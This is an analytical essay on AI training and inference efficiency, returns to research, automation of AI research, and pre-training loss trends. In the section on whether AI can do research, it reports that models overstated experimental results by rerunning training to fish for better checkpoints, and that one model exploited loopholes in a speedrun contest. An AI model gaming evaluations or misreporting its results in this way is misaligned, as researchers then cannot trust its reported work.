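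How much weaker depends on the gap between the two losses. Suppose Microsoft's loss is 2% higher than OpenAI's, and that loss falls with compute at the rates Magic measured on code, 4% to 9% for each tenfold increase. OpenAI's method could then have reached 0.819 with a third to three-fifths of the compute it used. Microsoft's gain, which is 4 times if the two losses are equal, would shrink to between 1.3 and 2.5 times.

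OpenAI had also trained newer models than that base model. The newest had losses below 0.8 on the same text, including one at about 0.76. So Microsoft had matched a strong recent model, but not the best one. These losses don't show which company trained more efficiently, because a lower loss can come from more compute as well as from a better method.

Microsoft had advertised a different kind of "10X" gain earlier in the year. Microsoft AI's keynote *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) described a model tuned for work in Excel as comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient. That figure applies to using a specialised model for one job, so forecasters can't use it to estimate the compute needed to train a general model.

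### Reasoning models as an efficiency gain

All the gains measured by loss are for base models, so they exclude any improvements developers make afterwards. Ivanov estimated the size of those improvements in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. The later models still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At a fixed perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, roughly half of recent progress in open models would not appear in a comparison like Magic's or Microsoft's.

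Training models to reason accounts for much of the reported gains. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long attempts, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. In *Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that, on some benchmarks, a model without this training would need roughly ten times as much training compute to achieve the same rise in scores. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement as being as big as the one from the Transformer.

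The baseline here was strong, because the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, competed with the best ordinary models of the day. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Other things also changed, including the amount of compute, so reasoning can't account for the whole difference.

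The extra training was cheap at first. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, needed about $294,000 of compute. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the base model at about $5.6 million.

The tenfold figure applies to only some tasks, mainly those with answers a computer can check, and it leaves out what users pay for the longer responses. The gain also can't count towards the two orders of magnitude of efficiency that Aschenbrenner forecast for base models, because he classed step-by-step reasoning as "unhobbling".

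### How fast the price of a given capability has fallen

For the years just before he wrote, Aschenbrenner relied partly on the falling price of models. Researchers have since measured prices much more carefully.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark. Hans Gundlach also led the experiments that retrained old networks. The team multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taking old prices from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. This counts the long answers of reasoning models, which a price per token ignores. They then fitted the equation

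ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in cost at a fixed score, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. They left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

On tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The software rate is much less certain than the science rate because it comes from only 21 prices for 19 models, compared with 138 prices for 93 models.

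To isolate technical progress, the team then looked at open-weight models. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell more slowly, and the team attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins on closed models. The team then divided the open-weight rate by the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, found gains of 3 to 12 times a year for open models, depending on the method.

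Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a faster fall. He tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023, that price has fallen by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a hard science test. In January 2025, scoring 75% on it with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

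How fast the price fell depended on how long a level of performance had been available. The price was falling by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reached that level, and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors offer it too. *The Price of Progress* reports a similar pattern, with costs falling by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of science scores and only 1.7 for the lowest.

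A third study, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), measured prices across the whole market instead of just the cheapest models. Zhu built a price index from 21,024 list prices, adjusted for capability as estimated from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, a factor of about 1.7, but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the test was weak because he had token counts from only one date.

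| Study | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks, since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, cheapest models for their score, 2024–2025 | 5–10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | About 3 times |
| Zhu | List price per token for models of all qualities, 2025–2026 | 1.7 times |

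These results are compatible. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every month gets roughly Roodman's rate. Zhu's index also includes the many models that nobody would choose on price alone.

Zhu found that the choice of tests also affects the estimated fall in price. When he removed six benchmarks that newer models might have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall shrank by half or more under two of his three ways of handling measurement error. A price adjusted for capability depends on how much better each new model is, which is harder to establish than the ranking.

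### Why a lower price doesn't mean less training compute

A price can fall 13-fold in a year with no improvement in training at all. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $5 to produce. The following changes, with invented numbers, then take place:

- Competition forces the company to sell at cost, which halves the price.
- Chips become 1.5 times cheaper for the same work.
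- Better serving software makes each chip 1.5 times as productive. It can answer many users' requests in one batch, store results it would otherwise recompute, or use shorter numbers.
- The company distils the model into one with a third of the parameters, which cuts the remaining cost to a third.

Together these cut the price by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 13.5, to 74 cents. The company's training compute went up, because it had to train both the large model and the small one distilled from it.

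The estimate of 3 times a year removes the first two effects but keeps the others. Gundlach and colleagues explain that their measure of algorithmic progress includes techniques such as shorter numbers and better scheduling, which don't strictly reduce the number of operations. It also includes distillation and smaller models trained on extra text. If a developer halves a model's size and uses three times as much text to make up for it, training takes 1.5 times as much compute, but the model is half as expensive to run. The price therefore falls even though training has become less efficient.

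Gains in training can also leave prices unchanged. Moonshot used its better training method to build a stronger model, Kimi K3, and released it without a discount, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Even if a developer uses a tenfold gain to lower prices, cutting parameters and training text by the same factor, each token becomes only about 3.2 times cheaper.

List prices can fall below cost. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors were covering AI companies' losses, so some of the price decline could come from subsidies to customers. This objection applies less to the prices of open-weight models, since many of the companies that host these models didn't pay to develop them.

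The price studies support a limited version of Aschenbrenner's argument. After adjustments, prices fell about threefold a year, which would be hard to explain if methods had stopped improving in 2024. But the price of reaching a fixed score measures only catch-up progress. Gundlach and colleagues report that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. On the science test, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending per run.

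Aschenbrenner's own example also compares the price of a follower, a cheap Google model, with the launch price of a leader, GPT-4. Prices fall fastest while followers are catching up.

### Which gains went beyond the best existing method

| Claim | Baseline | Measure of capability | Largest scale tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4, two years older | Not defined | Full-sized model | Over 10 |
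| Early reasoning models | Ordinary models of the time | Some benchmarks | Full-sized models | About 10 |
| Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick, one year older | Scaling-law fit | Small models | Over 10 |
| Muse Spark | Kimi K2 | Magic's reading of Meta's results | Small models | 3.3 |
| Magic | Four open-weight models | Bits per byte on unseen text | About 10²⁴ FLOP | 12–127 |
| MAI-Base-2 | Base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | Prediction of unseen text | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to 4 |
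| MAI-Base-2 | An unnamed DeepSeek model | Not stated | Probably extrapolated | 12 |

Reasoning is the clearest example of a tenfold gain over the best existing method. It raised the scores of the most capable models, and nobody had a better method for the same tasks. Microsoft's gain over OpenAI is also an advance on a leading developer's recent work, but it is at most fourfold, and smaller if MAI-Base-2 predicts OpenAI's test text slightly worse. Meta's tenfold gain came mostly from catching up with other developers, because the multiple falls by two-thirds or more when Kimi K2 replaces Llama 4 Maverick as the baseline.

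Magic's result is harder to interpret because its baselines were all open-weight models, which trail the closed ones. By Suleyman's figures, Microsoft's method is 12 times as efficient as DeepSeek's and 4 times as efficient as OpenAI's, which would make OpenAI's about 3 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. If he meant DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's method would be about 7 times as efficient as OpenAI's on maths papers and 16 times on private code. These estimates combine several companies' measurements on different texts, so they show only that Magic's gain probably comes from more than catching up with the closed developers.

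It is uncertain whether the gain would hold in a frontier-sized run. Magic's largest run used about a fiftieth of the compute of MAI-Base-2, and on all three of its main tests, the last increase in compute improved the score only about half as much as the one before. Some flattening is normal as loss approaches its floor, and the last increase was also somewhat smaller, at about eightfold. But if Magic's curve flattens sooner than its competitors' curves, its advantage will shrink as it trains larger models.

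## Can research keep finding gains as the easy ones are used up?

Researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli names two gains AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from web data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If the remaining gains are harder to find, efficiency can keep rising at the old rate only while research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Economists' standard model of this process predicts that progress will slow when research effort stops growing, but won't suddenly halt.

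### The research production model

Let A be efficiency and K the cumulative research input, which is all the work researchers have done so far and all the experiments they have run. The model is

A = Kʳ

with A and K both set at 1 on some starting date. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of K. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to study whether AI could speed up its own development.

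If efficiency triples every year while K doubles, then 2ʳ = 3, so r = ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. Suppose growth in K then slows from 100% to 23% a year. Even with the same returns to research, efficiency now grows by a factor of only 1.23^1.6, or about 1.4, each year instead of tripling.

Growth in K slows automatically if companies stop expanding their research. Suppose K has been doubling every year, and companies then hold research at the last year's level. If K is 1 at that point, the last year contributed 0.5, so K grows by 0.5 every year from then on:

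| Years of constant research | K | Growth in K that year | Efficiency gain that year | Total gain | Total gain if K had kept doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.9 times | 1.9 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 1.6 times | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 25% | 1.4 times | 4.3 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 20% | 1.3 times | 5.7 | 81 |
| 10 | 6 | 9% | 1.15 times | 17 | 59,000 |

Efficiency still improves by 15% in the tenth year. In this model, gains stop only if companies end all research or if r falls to zero, and nothing in the formula makes r fall. So a halt would need another cause, such as a physical limit or the loss of something else that research depends on.

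The model gives less support to Aschenbrenner's actual forecast. Four years of constant research raise efficiency 5.7-fold, which is less than the tenfold gain at the bottom of his range. With r at 1.6, K must grow 4.3-fold in four years to produce a tenfold gain, and 18-fold to produce the hundredfold gain he gives as his central estimate.

### Estimates of r and of research input

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) is the standard work on diminishing returns to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

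That finding is compatible with very fast progress. In the model, efficiency's annual growth rate is roughly r times the percentage by which that year's research increases K, so growth always slows if the research budget stays constant, whatever r is. Eth and Davidson report an r of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both figures may be somewhat high. Computing became cheaper for decades because companies kept expanding research and each doubling of research produced large efficiency gains.

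Estimates for software are lower:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | About 1 | None given | Cunningham and colleagues |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Tadepalli |
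| Linear programming | 1.1 | None given | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | None given | Eth and Davidson |

Aschenbrenner roughly estimates a hundredfold gain while a leading company's research effort grew tenfold, which implies an r of about 2. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4. This is higher than most estimates in the table because they include gains from post-training and from new abilities that efficiency measures miss.

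Inputs to AI research have been growing very fast. Tadepalli cites estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and that AI laboratories as a group grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not produce a released model.

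To combine staff and compute into one number, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. If a third goes to staff and the rest to experiments, research input grows at

(1/3) × ln 2.3 + (2/3) × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.07

in logarithms, which is a factor of 2.9 a year. They round this kind of figure to 3. Since efficiency also roughly tripled each year, r comes out at about 1.

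Growth like this can't last. At 2.3-fold a year, a company with 3,000 researchers would need 84,000 of them after four years.

### Why the estimates are fragile

An estimate of r is one uncertain growth rate divided by another. The numerator matters most, because published rates of efficiency progress differ so much:

| Efficiency gain per year | r, counting staff only (2.3 times a year) | r, counting staff and experiments (2.9 times a year) |
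|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 2.1 |

All three rates come from published work on language models. The lowest is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small-scale training, and the highest is Anson Ho's guess for all stages of training.

The periods often don't match either. Tadepalli points out that his staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while his main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that both had been steady for a long time, which isn't true after a sudden expansion. Suppose research input had grown by 20% a year for decades and then began growing 2.3-fold a year. K includes all the earlier work, so it would rise by only 38% in the first year of the boom. If the true r were 2, efficiency would improve 1.9-fold that year, but comparing this with the growth in staff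 would give an r of 0.8.

Headcount is also a poor measure of research, because it includes people in sales and operations and leaves out discoveries that a company copies from its rivals or from universities. For image recognition, researchers counted the people publishing papers on the subject, which assumes that the average author stayed equally productive as the field grew. Two researchers writing for Epoch AI concluded in November 2025 that the debate over self-improving AI rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and called for experiments in place of more arguments from historical trends.

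These errors can push r in either direction, so they don't favour pessimists or optimists, but they make a confident forecast of the rate of efficiency growth hard to defend. With K growing 23% a year, efficiency would grow 11% a year if r were 0.5 and 79% a year if r were 2.8.

### Does progress in methods need growing compute?

Every historical estimate for AI comes from years when compute was growing quickly. More compute lets researchers run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to their work may have come from the hardware. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in scale may also have opened up new easy ideas. If the scale stopped changing, those ideas would run out much sooner. For a world with fixed compute, they cut their best guess for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

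Scale-dependent improvements, like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, pay off only as training compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean by comparing two formulas for capability C, where T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10. Under the ordinary formula, raising A from 5 to 10 and then to 1,000 raises C from 50 to 100 and then to 10,000. Under the alternative, C rises from 50 to 100 and stays there, because the developer lacks the compute to benefit from the better methods. Under that formula, if compute stopped growing, capability would soon stop growing too, however much research companies did.

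This is the clearest way to get a halt from a model of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues present it as an extreme case, and it requires compute to stop growing. If T still grew by 50% a year, the efficiency that outsiders measure, C divided by T, could grow by 50% a year too.

They also reply that developers, expecting ever larger computers, may have found mostly large-scale methods for that reason. Only academics with small budgets had much reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. In a lasting compute shortage, companies would redirect their research, and progress might continue along a different path. No one can tell from the historical record how productive that path would be, because no leading company has had to take it.

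If a new idea shows its value only in a large run, testing it takes a lot of compute, and extra researchers are of little use without more of it. Eth and Davidson answer that efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When methods become three times as efficient, a company can train three times as many models of a given capability on the same chips. But the extra models help only if researchers can still learn from them, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that results from models far behind the frontier may no longer be informative.

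Extrapolating from small models reduces the need for big tests. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small tests can mislead, as Magic found.

How well researchers and experiments can replace each other is therefore an important unknown. The one attempt to estimate it from companies' past spending was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the staff alone would barely speed up progress, compute would be the bottleneck.

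Forecasts of AI progress during a compute slowdown depend on how closely improvements in methods follow growth in compute. METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the work of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker to attribute 46% of that growth to better methods. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the horizon would double about every 285 days. In their own forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume, more pessimistically, that spending on compute also drives improvements in methods. Under that assumption, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute and stops when compute stops growing.

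A plausible slowdown lies between those cases. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which together increase compute 3.75-fold a year. If investment stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, about 31% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If progress in methods slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would fall to about 1.4-fold. Even with that severe slowdown, efficiency would rise almost fourfold in four years.

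### Ceilings on efficiency

Some gains have limits that are easy to calculate. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if training software uses 50% of a chip's peak speed, engineers can at most double its output. Gains from shorter number formats are also limited, because a developer that already stores numbers in 4 bits can halve their length only twice more before reaching a single bit. A strict measure of compute efficiency excludes both kinds of gain.

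Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of web text is probably also a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for post-training, which companies can keep commissioning and which AI systems may help produce.

Overall gains can also be limited by one part of training that is hard to improve. Suppose a run uses 100 units of compute, 60 for one process and 40 for another. Making the larger process a hundred times more efficient cuts the total to 40.6 units, an overall gain of about 2.5 times. Improving that process further can save at most another 0.6 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Progress could appear to stop fairly suddenly, and the stall would last until researchers found a way to improve the other process.

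The limit on learning efficiency itself, meaning how much a system can learn from a given number of operations, is unknown. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so Eth and Davidson conclude that r must eventually fall to zero. They see no good reason to think that the limit is close, and support this with a comparison to human learning. Estimates of the brain's computing power centre on about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years contain about 10⁹ seconds. By that count, growing up and becoming a productive adult takes

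10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The largest AI training runs now use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. If people learn comparable skills with a hundredth of that compute, learning methods at least a hundred times as efficient must be physically possible.

The comparison is open to several objections. The estimate of the brain's power is very rough. If the brain does a hundred times more useful computation than Eth and Davidson assume, the gap disappears, and if it does a hundred times less, the gap grows to 10,000-fold. Newborns also don't start from nothing, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Part of that search might count towards the compute humans need to learn, although developers don't count the compute used in years of earlier design research towards a model's final training run either. Large models learn far more facts and languages than any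 person, so their task may be bigger. And the brain's way of learning might work poorly on chips, which move data differently.

Given this uncertainty, the comparison is weak evidence about the size of the remaining gap, but better evidence that today's methods are not close to a universal limit. We can infer little from it about how quickly anyone will close the gap. Some kinds of model could also be trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies training a GPT-4-level model with about 10²³ FLOP, which is possible in principle because GPT-4 lacks many of an adult's abilities.

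Genewein and colleagues think that current trends might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that AI progress under current methods might equally reach its natural limits by then. Growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, and it is hard to tell from the early part where the curve will bend.

### Can AI systems do the research?

Companies can't double their staff every year for long, but they can run more copies of their models. If AI systems did all the research, research input would rise with efficiency, because the same chips could run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

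In that situation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before, while twice as much AI labour is available to do it. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with r at 0.7, AI software performance rises about 30-fold in the first year.

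People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research output. They estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes about 15% more efficiency. With r at about 1, the next 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research. Without more staff or hardware, the loop can therefore sustain itself only if a model that is one point better raises research output by at least 15%.

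Cunningham and colleagues find that AI's boost to productivity has fallen short of what research needs to keep finding gains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold rise in productivity, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect each further point to have a larger effect.

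The conclusion depends heavily on r. In their formula, the threshold is 1 ÷ (6.5 × r). If r is 1.9, one of the published estimates for language models, the threshold falls to 8%, and 9% would exceed it. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 31%. Tadepalli used a different model, and progress accelerated by itself in 49% of his simulations, though he says this share is not a probability.

Epoch AI has tested more directly whether AI can make discoveries. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

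OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. The 15% figure takes into account that GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training much slower, while a more generous assessment gives 35%. The method also mostly copied techniques that the model had already learned.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers would have to check such work carefully, which would offset some of the labour the models save.

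Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave it up after several failures. Neither fully matched the original result. Owen and Bye infer that both having an idea and carrying it out are still bottlenecks. The experiment covers only one discovery, in post-training, and sets a demanding standard because the method took talented people a long time to find. They also note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

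AI does better when the goal is narrow and a computer can score the result. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 set the best time, though it also exploited loopholes in the rules. Cunningham and colleagues report on a similar contest to speed up the training of a small language model. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents seem to have used up the easy gains quickly and so far have been much less useful for the hard ones.

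Companies are nonetheless using far more AI in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding tasks on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Any fixed estimate of what AI adds to research will soon be out of date, and better estimates may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

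### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much too weak to run away. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that progress speeds up much less than the impressive figures for AI's contribution suggest. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so he thinks companies may need better AI to avoid slowing down.

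Naam draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures, 9% against a threshold of 15%, imply a gap of less than twofold. Under their formula, Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times would mean that 16 points of progress on the ECI had raised research output only 1.3- to 1.6-fold, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop 4 to 7 times too weak, close to Naam's range. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI speeds up researchers, and self-reports are poor evidence of that.

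In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers sceptics of self-improvement in general. He agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he does not see this as a reason to expect a long delay. Naam himself says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

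Another reply is that the loop can matter without running away. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, said he was agnostic about it but that AI was improving very fast anyway. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has since grown more doubtful that discussions of AI safety should centre on such an explosion. There are also reasons to doubt its most extreme versions. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time taken by each trip round the loop shrinks towards zero, and training a large model currently takes months. Epoch AI adds that even millions of AI researchers might be unable to divide their work and recombine it efficiently.

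Aschenbrenner's forecast needs AI to make up for only part of the growth in staff and budgets that companies can't sustain, which is much less than a runaway loop. In the earlier example, K had been doubling and companies then froze research at the last year's level. If AI made the same staff and experiments 50% more productive each year, K would grow about 7-fold in four years instead of threefold. With r at 1.6, efficiency would then rise 22-fold instead of 5.7-fold, which is well inside his range of 10 to 1,000 but far below his best guess of 100. If r were 1, efficiency would rise only 7-fold, and a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce the gain further.

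## Have the trends in compute and capability held up?

In late 2024, a few months after Aschenbrenner advised readers to trust the trendline, several prominent people said that pre-training, the source of most past progress, was reaching its limits. We can now check their predictions and his against two more years of data.

### The wall that people expected in 2024

In June 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable human writing. They expected developers to have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

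Other doubts were about results. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A month later he told a research conference that pre-training in its current form would end, because there is only one internet to train on. He expected progress to come from other methods. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further, arguing that language models in general had reached diminishing returns.

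Aschenbrenner had already dismissed such talk, saying that people had wrongly predicted every year for a decade that progress would stall. One of his examples was the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that no AI would get A grades on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Aschenbrenner chose examples that suited his case, so they don't show how often such predictions fail.

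The broad prediction of a plateau was wrong. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen faster since September 2024 than before. The narrower claim about pre-training was much more accurate for a while, judging by figures OpenAI published in November 2026.

### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

Pachocki released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had held out of training. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the test text (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). These scores mean that GPT-4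 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the recent model about 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

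So Sutskever was roughly right about OpenAI's pre-training for about two years. But a flat loss doesn't mean efficiency had stopped improving, because a company can use a gain to make an equally good model more cheaply. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, cost customers far less than GPT-4. If OpenAI trained it with much less compute, efficiency rose while the loss stayed flat. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether efficiency rose.

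The shape of the record may also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the newer models' progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

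Even if the acceleration is real, it could be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pre-training, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from that time, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If this explanation is right, the fair measure of progress is the average over the slow and fast periods together. From GPT-4's release to November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15 in 3.7 years, or 0.04 a year, about a quarter of the recent rate.

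Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the recent rate, about a year and a half to two years at the average rate, and about three years at the old rate.

### What raised capability in the meantime

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example of progress without better pre-training. GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. If those scores are ECI points, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning produced a gain in about a year that would have taken almost four years at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training.

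Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but says it does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

Developers also got more out of text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) credited better public data with a 12-fold gain in an experiment with old and new datasets. Synthetic text and material written by paid experts added to the supply, and the 2024 estimate of the internet's size counted neither. It is unknown whether the leading companies have used all the useful public text, and the period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected them to do so has only just begun.

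The remaining replacement was compute spent when a model is used. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models generate intermediate steps before they answer. They add that extra compute in initial training also continued to help. In February 2026 they thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically.

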